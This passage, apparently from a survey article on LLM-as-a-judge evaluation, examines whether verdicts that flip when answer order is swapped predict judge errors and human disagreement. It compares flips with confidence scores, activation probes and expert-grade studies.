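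Some published accuracy figures can't be used for this comparison because they count every flipped pair as an error. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses a measure called consistent accuracy, which counts a judge as right only if it picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that is right in both orders on 60% of pairs and flips on 20% has a consistent accuracy of 60%, but a single verdict per pair would be right 70% of the time on average.

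### Predicting a flip before the second call

Shaik and colleagues also tried to predict a flip from the first call alone. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers recorded these numbers at four depths, just before the judge wrote its verdict. They then fitted a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

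$$P(\text{flip}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers used the swapped verdicts only to mark which training pairs had flipped. They tested each probe on questions left out of its training.

The AUROC in this table is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pair that flips above one that doesn't:

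| Judge | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Probe | Combined simple predictors | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Probe on MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 37.9% | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 17.2% | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 17.3% | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 19.2% | 0.734 |

The simple predictors were the judge's stated confidence, the margin between its scores for the two possible verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer it chose. A judge that leans towards the first position will flip mostly on pairs where it picked the first answer, so a probe that only detected the choice would seem to predict flips. To rule this out, Shaik and colleagues also compared flipped and steady pairs with the same first verdict. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.614 and 0.785, but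 they still beat the simple predictors by at least 0.108.

The researchers trained the probes on JudgeBench, then tested them on MT-Bench without changing them. Flips were much rarer on MT-Bench, and the probes ranked its pairs about as well as they had on JudgeBench, or better. The probes therefore detect something that is not specific to JudgeBench's questions.

The probe has the same weakness as the swap when used to choose what experts should review. A perfect flip predictor would flag the same verdicts as the swap, so it would also miss wrong verdicts that don't flip. It also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. It saves a second call to the judge, but that call costs little compared with an expert's time. Shaik and colleagues didn't test how many calls a team would save in practice.

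A probe can instead learn to predict whether the verdict is correct, but training it requires reference labels. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used about 23,000 labelled pairs. With Qwen 32B as the judge on JudgeBench, the probe's estimate of the chance that a verdict was right was off by about 6 percentage points on average. The judge's stated confidence was off by 11 points, and the level of agreement among ten runs was off by 28. On RewardBench, an easier collection of pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, the probe's estimates were too cautious and were off by 11 points, compared with only 3 for the stated confidence.

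Those figures measure calibration, but a review trigger depends on ranking. If a probe puts every probability 10 points too low, its calibration is poor but the same items still come first in the queue. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that internal signals can also pick out errors. It identifies directions in judges' activations that correspond to known biases, and a linear projection onto them predicted failures on three benchmarks not used to find the directions.

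### What a swap adds to the judge's confidence

Many judges can give a probability with their first verdict. A second call is worth making only if it exposes errors that the probability doesn't. Li and colleagues tested this by having Jev and 15 other judges assess 1,850 pairs in both orders, 1,500 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench. Jev returns label probabilities and no text. The general-purpose language models had to state a probability for each answer without explaining it.

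Jev flipped more often when its confidence was low. It flipped on 46% of pairs when its confidence in the first order was below 0.6, and on 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the next three bands. Only three of its 95 flips were among the 1,293 pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9. A team that already reviews everything below 0.9 would therefore add only three pairs to its queue by swapping the answers. GPT-6 showed the same pattern, with all 23 of its flips below 0.9.

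For other judges, most flips came at a confidence of 0.9 or more: 70% for Qwen3.5 27B, 64% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For these judges, the swap reveals unstable verdicts that a confidence threshold would accept.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders makes the confidence score reflect flips. If a confident verdict flips, the average moves towards 0.5, so a verdict that looked nearly certain can become one of the first to review. Averaging usually adds little when an unsure verdict flips, because that pair was already near the front of the queue after the first call.

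Li and colleagues measured how well confidence separated wrong verdicts from right ones, first with one order and then with the average of both:

| Judge | Flips at confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 3 of 95 | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| GPT-6 | 0 of 23 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 45 | 0.873 | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 77 | 0.817 | 0.905 |
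| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 of 152 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 131 of 187 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28 of 230 | 0.631 | 0.775 |

Using the second order greatly improved error detection for the judges that flipped while confident, but made no useful difference for Jev or GPT-6. With both orders, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence detected errors better than any other judge's. GPT-4.1 mini fits this pattern less well. Only 12% of its flips were confident, but it flipped often, and its confidence in a single order was a poor indicator of errors.

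Averaging changed the accuracy of each judge in the table by less than one percentage point over the 1,850 pairs, but it helped identify which verdicts to doubt.

### Passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

Li and colleagues also built a review system around Jev's confidence, with GPT-6 as the reviewer instead of a person. Jev's verdict stood if its confidence, averaged over both orders, was at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair afresh and its verdict replaced Jev's. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, the system sent 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs Jev had judged wrongly. The system was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much.

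Swapping the order of the answers contributed little to this. In a comparison that also included 3,000 factual checks of single answers, the system did equally well overall whether it used Jev's confidence from one order or both. On JudgeBench, where Jev flips most, using both orders raised the system's accuracy from 98.2% to 99.1% of GPT-6's.

The threshold of 0.9 did not suit every task. The researchers ran a second test on harder material, using 100 labelled pairs from each of two new sets to choose stricter thresholds, 0.95 and 0.99. The system then matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on the remaining 570 pairs, but it had to pass 74% of them on for review. That is practical when the reviewer is another model, but few teams could send three-quarters of their verdicts to human experts.

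A judge's confidence can also fail to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Li and colleagues asked Jev to check 200 chatbot responses for false claims, without giving it evidence to check them against. Jev agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but its average confidence was 0.91. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.498, about the same as chance. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 did no better. Each item was a single response, so swapping the order of responses was not possible either.

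### Flips and confidence compared

In the published figures for JudgeBench's 350 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in both orders on 289 and flipped on 45, which leaves 16 that it got wrong both times. It made 44 errors in the first order, 16 on those pairs and 28 on pairs that flipped, so reviewing every flip would catch 28 of the 44.

The same subtraction works for other judges. A flip is a yes-or-no signal, so its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong verdicts that flipped and the share of right verdicts that did. The last column is the AUROC of the judge's confidence in the first order:

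| Judge | Errors, first order | On flipped pairs | Wrong in both orders | Caught by reviewing flips | AUROC of the flip | AUROC of confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 126 | 58 | 68 | 46% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84 | 59 | 25 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79 | 35 | 44 | 44% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Jev | 75 | 23 | 52 | 31% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 28 | 16 | 64% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
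| GPT-5.2 | 39 | 13 | 26 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 6 | 18 | 25% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 | 24 | 2 | 22 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.91 |

For four of the eight judges, flips were a better indicator of errors than confidence, even though a yes-or-no signal can't rank one flipped pair above another. Confidence was clearly better for the other four. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is more accurate than Jev and its flips are much more informative than Jev's.

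The first order happened to make flips look more useful for both Gemini judges, because it put the better answer in the position they favor less more often than the second order did. Averaged over the two orders, reviewing flips would catch 63% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 58% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The flip's AUROC would be 0.74 for Flash and 0.76 for Pro, still higher than that of their confidence in the first order.

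Li and colleagues got these results with one way of asking: they requested a verdict and probabilities with no explanation, and ran most of the reasoning models at low effort. Under those conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 12.9% of JudgeBench pairs and GPT-5.4 on 5.2%. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only 2.0% and GPT-5.4 on 10.5%. A team therefore can't rely on published results to tell whether its judge's flips are informative, and has to run a labelled sample through its own setup.

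### The ceiling for a strong judge

GPT-6 is in the bottom row of the table because it so rarely flips. It changed its verdict on 0.9% of JudgeBench pairs and was wrong on 6.9%. Even if every flip marked an error, flips could account for only a small share of the total:

$$\text{share of errors caught} \le \frac{\text{flip rate}}{\text{error rate}} = \frac{0.9}{6.9} \approx 13\%.$$

On RewardBench, 1.5% of verdicts flip and 7.5% are wrong, so reviewing flipped verdicts could catch at most 20% of the errors. Only about half of flipped verdicts are wrong, so the expected share is closer to 10% on RewardBench and 7% on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the flipped verdicts included two of the 24 errors.

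No threshold can raise this ceiling, because the swap produces no more flips to review, whereas raising a confidence threshold can send more pairs to review. GPT-6's confidence was below 0.9 on 51 JudgeBench pairs, which included 18 of its 24 errors. An expert who checked those 51 would find an error in about one of every three. Reviewing only the flipped verdicts would cover three pairs, two of them errors. Those three are well worth reviewing, but the other 22 errors would go unreviewed.

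Rewording or repeating the request doesn't look more promising for this judge. Li and colleagues sent 96 repeated requests and 48 requests with a paraphrased rubric to GPT-6, and none of its verdicts changed. The 48 examples are too few to rule out a flip rate of several per cent under rewording. But even if 3% of verdicts flipped and half of those were wrong, rewording would still leave most of the errors unflagged.

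### When the label may be wrong

The ceiling on RewardBench assumes that all of GPT-6's disagreements with the labels are errors, but some of the labels are doubtful. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces the problem in the chat pairs to how RewardBench's makers chose the better answer. For some of these pairs, they took two models with very different win rates on another benchmark and labelled the stronger model's answer as better. People checked the result, but without a separate rubric for content. In one mislabelled pair, the prompt asks the model to play a climber on the summit of Everest, and the answer labelled as better is a refusal.

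Other evidence supports the labels. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students in language technology checked the 50 RewardBench tasks that ten leading models most often got wrong. The majority vote of three annotators agreed with 98% of the labels.

Li and colleagues found more problems with the labels when they examined the pairs that newer and stronger judges missed. A team member reviewed these pairs without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model also reviewed them, and an author settled any disagreements between the two. Among 400 RewardBench pairs, Jev and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 14. The reviewers agreed with the label on four and with the judges on five, and could not pick a winner for the other five. This check covered different pairs from the earlier one. A stronger judge also no longer makes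 the obvious mistakes, so its remaining "errors" are more likely to come from faulty labels.

Li and colleagues replaced the benchmark's label with the reviewers' decision wherever the reviewers reached one. With these labels, GPT-6's accuracy on the 400 pairs was 95.2%. If its error rate on all of RewardBench were also 4.8%, the ceiling would rise from 20% to 31%. On JudgeBench, GPT-6's accuracy rises only from 93.1% to 93.7%, which increases the ceiling from 13% to 14%.

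That small change understates the doubt about the labels, because the correction keeps the original label wherever the reviewers were undecided. On GPT-6's 24 supposed JudgeBench errors, they confirmed the label five times, sided with GPT-6 twice and could not pick a winner 17 times. In several cases they found both answers acceptable. Most of the errors that no swap would expose might therefore have gone uncorrected even if an expert had reviewed them. By contrast, the reviewers agreed with the labels on 56 of the 60 pairs counted as wins for GPT-6 over Jev and were undecided on the other four.

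A label can also be correct by a different criterion from the one the judge applied. In one JudgeBench problem, the model has to choose how far a parachutist has fallen against air resistance when he reaches a given speed. The answer labelled better picks the correct option, 345 metres, after a flawed derivation. The other ends at 270 metres. Jev preferred the second with a confidence of 0.91, while GPT-6 preferred the first. The instructions mentioned both correctness and reasoning, so a judge could mark down the correct answer for its flawed derivation. Telling Jev to put the final answer first raised its accuracy on JudgeBench only from 78.6% to 79.4%, which suggests that few of its errors arose this way.

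### Wrong in both orders

A judge that prefers elaborate writing will prefer it in either position. RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, can test for this preference because it gives each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. Li and colleagues took 500 of its prompts and compared every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one, in both orders. Jev was right 85.4% of the time when the styles matched and 76.6% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy dropped only from 91.8% to 90.1%.

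Jev's flip rate was only slightly higher on misleading pairs, where the worse answer was more elaborate, than on all the other pairs (9.6% versus 7.9%), but its error rate was nearly twice as high (23.4% versus 12.6%). Swapping the order of the answers therefore gave little warning of the extra errors. With half of the flipped verdicts wrong, reviewing every flip would catch about 31% of the errors on the other pairs but only 21% on the misleading ones. Nearly four in five of Jev's errors on the misleading pairs were the same in both orders. A strong bias toward elaborate answers can even prevent a flip, by making the judge pick the wrong answer in both orders on a close pair where its verdict might otherwise have changed.

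Jev's confidence also separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well on the misleading pairs, with an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.839 when the styles matched. When its confidence, averaged over both orders, was at least 0.9, Jev was wrong on 57 of 720 misleading pairs and 25 of 839 pairs with matching styles. Raising the threshold to 0.99 left only five errors among the accepted misleading pairs but sent 76% of all misleading pairs to review.

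A team that suspects this bias could use RM-Bench's method, rewriting the more elaborate answer concisely and asking the judge again. The rewrite must preserve the content, and Li and colleagues caution that restyling can alter details. This also takes more work than a swap, because someone has to produce and check a new text for every item.

Style is only one source of stable error. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), judges checked an answer against several constraints one at a time. Their correctness and consistency were related, but neither could substitute for the other. Judges were good at recognising constraints that an answer had met and worst at recognising those it had only partly met. A judge that tends to count partly met constraints as met can make that mistake every time.

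Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions and measured the share of errors that stayed consistent across rewordings and other changes. It was 48% on the easier of two levels of a multiple-choice exam for financial analysts and 83% on calculations where the model had to produce its own number. Among the consistent wrong answers, 78% were identical in every variant.

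These two models also shared 159 stable errors, about 3.5 times as many as Zhang and colleagues would expect if the models failed independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern among AI judges. It compared the 84 most confident errors of a model called Decider with the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. Of those 252 verdicts, 218 matched Decider's wrong verdict, compared with about 121 expected if the errors were independent.

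Consulting another model would leave most of those errors in place, so a person would have to find them. But the person might not consider some of them errors. Five of the most confident mistakes examined in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were grades for an answer's coherence. All five judges in the comparison gave the top grade, and the human label was one step lower.

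## Whether human graders differ on the same items

Suppose that several experts, instead of one, grade every pair on which a judge flips, without seeing its verdicts. What one reviewer's time achieves then depends on how their grades turn out:

| Experts' grades | What a review by one expert achieves |
| --- | --- |
| They agree with one another but not with the judge's original verdict | It corrects the label |
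| They agree with one another and with the original verdict | It confirms the label and changes nothing |
| They disagree with one another | It adds an opinion that the next expert might reverse |

When the experts agree on a winner and the judge can't declare a tie, half of its flipped verdicts are wrong on average, so a reviewer will correct about as many labels as they confirm. If experts disagree on 40 of 100 flipped pairs, the reviewer will correct about 30 labels, confirm about 30 and settle 40 by personal preference. If experts disagree on 10, the reviewer will correct about 45.

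### Flips on texts that people had rated

Brocai and Becker measured where flips occur, using two collections of texts with human ratings. CLEAR contains excerpts for school reading. Teachers compared them in pairs and chose the one that students would find easier to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains students' argumentative essays, which people graded from 1 to 6. Six small AI judges compared pairs from 200 texts in each collection, in both orders.

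The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge preferred the same text both times. Close pairs are roughly the quarter with the smallest gaps in human rating, and distant pairs the quarter with the largest:

| Judge | CLEAR, close | CLEAR, distant | ASAP, close | ASAP, distant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
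| Ministral-3-3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Every judge flipped more often on pairs of texts with similar human ratings. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 34% of pairs in the quarter with the closest teacher ratings and 4% in the quarter with the most distant ratings. It flipped on 20% of all pairs, so the closest quarter accounted for about 42% of its flips and the most distant quarter about 5%. A reviewer checking those flips would rarely see two texts that the teachers had rated far apart.

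The ASAP essays have whole-number grades, so the close pairs there are essays with the same grade. These account for about 40% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips on that collection. The human grades name no winner for such a pair, although a finer scale might. (The two GPT models don't allow fully repeatable output, so some of their flips may be random variation between runs.)

Brocai and Becker also ranked the texts from each judge's verdicts and compared that ranking with the human one. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, a judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.897 with how well its ranking matched the human one. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.559, which could be due to chance with so few combinations.

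The difference makes sense because overall consistency mostly reflects pairs that are not far apart, where a flip has little effect on the ranking. A flip on a pair that is far apart suggests that the judge rates quality differently than people do.

In an extreme example, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all CLEAR pairs, and virtually every flip favoured the text shown first. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.676 with the teachers', close to the 0.691 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78% of pairs. The flips cancelled out, and the remaining verdicts were enough to put the texts in roughly the right order. Without Gemma-3-4B, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.86 for distant pairs and only about 0.25 for all pairs. The result for distant pairs therefore doesn't depend on that one judge, but it still comes from a few small models and two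 collections of school texts.

### Close ratings and divided experts

Experts can agree on how two texts compare even when the texts' ratings are close. If two excerpts were identical except for one difficult sentence, their ratings would be nearly equal, but every teacher would pick the same one as easier. Graders could also disagree about two essays whose average grades are well apart, if some care most about evidence and others care most about style. Brocai and Becker write that, to their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement between annotators tracks the gap in ratings.

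Early results encouraged people to treat an AI judge's flipped verdicts and disagreement among human graders as the same thing. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with human graders rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference in win rate between the two models being compared grew. Brocai and Becker cite the same study as showing that people also disagree with one another most on close pairs. But the difference in that study was between the models' overall win rates, and a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

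A newer result doesn't fit that pattern. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons in which two screened experts and two crowd workers graded every pair of answers. It sorted the comparisons into three groups by the quality gap between the two models. The experts' majority verdict differed from the crowd workers' on 48.1% of comparisons in the group with the smallest gap and 51.4% in the group with the largest, so the gap made almost no difference.

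This evidence is weaker than it looks because it measures disagreement between two kinds of grader, not among experts. A "majority" of two experts also depends on a tie-breaking rule whenever they disagree, which they did on 50.1% of the comparisons. The evidence is still a reason to measure disagreement directly instead of inferring it from a gap.

Jha also looked at the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. So on some items, whom the team hires determines whether a review corrects or confirms the judge's verdict. The three judges in the study agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points on the items where their verdicts didn't flip.

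### The argument against human labels

Feng and colleagues, who built the SAGE test, argue that human labels are too unreliable to be the standard for AI judges because people disagree with one another, miss small mistakes in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. To measure the disagreement, they had 20 graduate-level graders compare answers to 50 questions. Each pair was graded in both orders, always by different people.

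The two people's verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs in the easy version and 33.2% in the hard version. These figures measure disagreement between people, possibly with some position bias mixed in. They don't measure how often one person would contradict their own verdict, so we can't conclude from them that people are less steady than AI judges.

They do allow a rough comparison with flips. The 13 judges' flip rate averaged 14.7% on the easy version and 41.3% on the hard one, so flips and human disagreement were both more common when the answers were closer in quality. But they could still occur on different pairs. If they were unrelated within the hard version, they would coincide on about 14% of its pairs by chance (0.413 × 0.332). In that case, a flip on a pair known to be hard would not help predict whether experts would disagree about it.

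Feng and colleagues propose consistency tests as a substitute for human labels. They report that judges with more flips also made more errors on two labelled benchmarks, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 across the 13 judges. These correlations help someone choosing between judges, but they don't show that a particular flipped verdict is wrong. They also rely on labels from the kind of benchmark that Feng and colleagues distrust.

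Some human labels are easy to change. When a grader's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the grader GPT-4's judgment. Graders called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may therefore confirm it too readily, so a team that wants independent opinions should hide the verdict until the reviewer has decided.

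### When people agree and the judge repeats its mistake

Consistency can't replace human labels if a judge steadily gives scores that people would agree are wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small local judges for this. Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and any two of them had an average correlation of 0.967. Each judge scored every response three times with the same rubric:

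| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with the human average | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 | +9.5 |

If experts reviewed every response whose score changed, they would see only 8 of Llama's 300 responses and 23 of Qwen's. Nearly all of the error is therefore in scores that never changed. One expert could have corrected most of those scores, because the nine human graders agreed closely.

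Much of Llama's error came from scoring too high. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove the average bias without any review, but the correlation would stay at 0.275 because the judge would still rank the responses incorrectly. In mathematics, its scores barely correlated with the human ones (0.026).

The setting exaggerates the problem. The responses came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and people may have agreed so well because many of the responses were clearly bad. Both judges date from 2024, and a low temperature may have helped keep their scores steady. The study is good evidence that people can agree while a steady judge is wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current judges.

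### Comparing flips with disagreement item by item

The most direct evidence comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. The three researchers and 13 language models independently decided whether each text belonged to a category, such as negative campaigning. The texts came from politicians and others rather than from AI, but labelling them is much like checking an answer against one yes-or-no item in a rubric.

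For most of the models, small changes to the prompt altered the label significantly more often on texts where the three people disagreed. A flip after a rewording can therefore suggest that people would disagree too. Repeated runs of one model also gave some indication of which texts were ambiguous, but how much varied.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. After Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases for one of the 14 studies, agreement among the three human graders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (Krippendorff's alpha). A better rubric can also make an AI judge more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had judges write criteria once per question and apply them to every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16.1%.

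The three coders had no training or practice round, so a professional team might disagree less. Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists for two of the studies to check whether they would also be divided. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the 13 models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time where the models were most divided. However, this result is based on disagreement among a panel of models, and one judge's flips may be less informative.

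Verdicts that flip on a rerun, at least, seem to be a poor guide to where human graders disagree. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared how widely an AI judge spreads its probability over the possible verdicts with the spread of human labels. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human verdicts, the correlation was weak in most settings and absent when Llama 3.1 8B compared pairs. On 1,000 responses that people had rated for five qualities, it was weak for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and absent for complexity and verbosity. Since the spread of the judge's probability also determines how often a sampled verdict changes on a rerun, reruns can't track human disagreement much better.

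A strong judge may also flip too rarely to mark most of the items people disagree on. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), AI judges and people compared research ideas. When the order of the ideas was swapped, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its verdict in at least 89.0% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.8 in at least 80.3%. Two people gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time. Even if every flip fell on a comparison where people disagreed, flips would mark at most about 20% of those comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 35% for Claude Opus 4.8.

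Those ceilings are rough because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same comparisons. They also depend on what counts as disagreement. Two people named opposite winners only 10% of the time, and in the other disagreements one of them declared a tie. The judge's verdict could in principle flip on every comparison where people named opposite winners, but the study reports flips and human disagreement separately, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

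### Experts in law and medicine

Human experts can differ widely on an answer that AI judges grade alike. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 exam answers from 0 to 10. All had the official grading regulation and a model answer. On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with one another as well as the three main AI judges did.

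On the other question, three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the regulation doesn't specify how to grade such answers. The examiners gave one of these answers grades of 1, 7 and 8. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5 or 6. If a single examiner had reviewed the models' middling grade, it would have become either very low or good, depending on the examiner.

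None of the 26 AI judges consistently graded these answers as the strictest examiner did. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of them 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge for its agreement with a human panel favours the majority's reading. A team that chose its judge this way might never see from the judge's grades that a respectable minority of experts would fail an answer.

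Agreement between judges is different from one judge's consistency across reruns. The study includes several expert grades, and its three main judges also graded each of the 15 answers three more times. But three contested answers are too few to show whether a judge's reruns vary more on answers that examiners disagree on.

In medicine, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) used a panel of five judges to grade clinical reasoning against a rubric. The judges disagreed most on criteria that an independent expert audit had flagged as under-specified, such as one about a heart-failure treatment whose correct use depends on the period. This again is disagreement between judges rather than flips by a single judge. No study in medicine, law or education seems to have compared one judge's flips with several experts' grades on a large enough set of items, though one may exist.

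### Predicting disagreement from the text

A team can also look for doubtful grades without running the judge again. Ehara (2026), in *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, tested one way on 10,004 English sentences. Two experts had already rated each sentence on the six-level scale for language learners, from A1 (easiest) to C2 (hardest), and two AI judges did the same.

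The method needs only the sentences and the judge's levels. A small, separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar language near one another. Ehara averages the embeddings for each of the two levels that the judge used most. The line from the easier average to the harder one gives a direction, $w$, along which sentences should become more difficult. For sentence $i$, with embedding $x_i$ and level $\ell_i$, the consistency score is

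$$s_i = \sum_{j:\,\ell_j<\ell_i} w\cdot(x_i-x_j) \;+\; \sum_{j:\,\ell_j>\ell_i} w\cdot(x_j-x_i).$$

The score is high if the sentence lies beyond the sentences the judge called easier on the line and before those it called harder. A low score means the level the judge gave doesn't fit the sentence's place on the line, so the sentence goes to a person.

The table gives each signal's AUROC for finding sentences on which the judge and the expert differ:

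| Judge and expert | Judge's probability for its level | Embedding score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, expert A | 0.561 | 0.606 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, expert B | 0.558 | 0.547 |
| Qwen3-235B, expert A | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-235B, expert B | 0.539 | 0.537 |

The embedding score did better than the judge's probability for expert A and slightly worse for expert B, but neither was much better than guessing. The embedding score did better at the top of its ranking. All 20 of the GPT-OSS-120B levels it ranked as most doubtful differed from expert A's, compared with 16 of 20 for the judge's probability. But such differences were common, and even a variant that ranked the sentences almost at random had 11 in its top 20.

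Unlike checking for flips, calculating the score for old grades doesn't require paying for more calls to the judge. The score needs an ordered scale and a quality that shows in the wording, so it doesn't suit choices between two answers, and Ehara cautions against applying it directly to mathematics or science. Ehara didn't test it against reruns or rewordings, so it is unclear which would find more of the differences. The results also treat each expert separately, so they don't show whether a flagged sentence is one where both experts would correct the judge or one where the experts disagree with each other.

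### A study that could answer the question

Some data already exist for checking whether experts disagree on the pairs where an AI judge flips. Jha had three judges each compare 2,500 MultiPref pairs in both orders, and they reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the pairs. Even the judge that flipped least did so on about 600 pairs, each graded by two experts. Jha reports the flips and the experts' disagreement separately, but counting how often both occur on the same pair would need no new labels.

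Two experts per pair are too few for a firm answer, though. If expert opinion on a pair is evenly divided, two experts will still agree half the time, while five will all agree only one time in 16. With five experts per pair, far fewer divided pairs would look settled.

A new study could select equal numbers of flipped and steady pairs and have five experts grade each one without seeing the judge's verdicts. It needs the steady pairs to show whether experts disagree more on flipped pairs or just disagree often. The judge should grade each pair several times in each order, to separate the effect of order from random variation. It should also report its confidence, so the study can test whether flips provide information that confidence doesn't.

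If experts are divided on 40% of flipped pairs and 20% of steady ones, the study would need about 80 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That means about 800 expert grades. This is manageable for short answers, but for professional work like that in *GDPval*, where one comparison takes more than an hour, it would take nearly five months of full-time grading.

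Researchers could reduce the cost by using existing expert grades, since they would then only have to pay for calls to a judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians graded the correctness of answers to a core set of 200 items, and pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were (an alpha of 0.208, compared with 0.598 for correctness), so one expert's opinion of an item's difficulty is a poor substitute for grades from several experts.

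## Tests of sending flipped verdicts to review

A review trigger has to beat checking the same number of items at random. In 2023, Wang and colleagues ran an early direct test of one on their 80 questions, each with one answer from Vicuna-13B and one from ChatGPT. Each judge wrote an explanation and then scored both answers, three times with the answers in each order, at a temperature of 1. This gave six verdicts per question from each judge, each a win, a loss or a tie for Vicuna.

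To rank the questions for review, they used entropy, a measure of how mixed the six verdicts are. If $p_v$ is the share of the six that give verdict $v$, then

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v.$$

Suppose Vicuna wins all three times when its answer comes first and loses all three times when it comes second. The entropy is 0 in either order alone, and more reruns in that order would suggest a steady judge. Across both orders, half the verdicts are wins and half are losses, so the entropy is 0.69.

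A question with four wins, a tie and a loss has an entropy of 0.87, so it goes to human review ahead of the complete reversal, even though most of its verdicts name the same winner. A team that mainly wants to catch the effect of order should compare the verdicts from the two orders directly.

### Sixteen reviews out of eighty

Human verdicts replaced the judge's on the 16 questions (20%) with the highest entropy. On the rest, the answer with the higher average score won.

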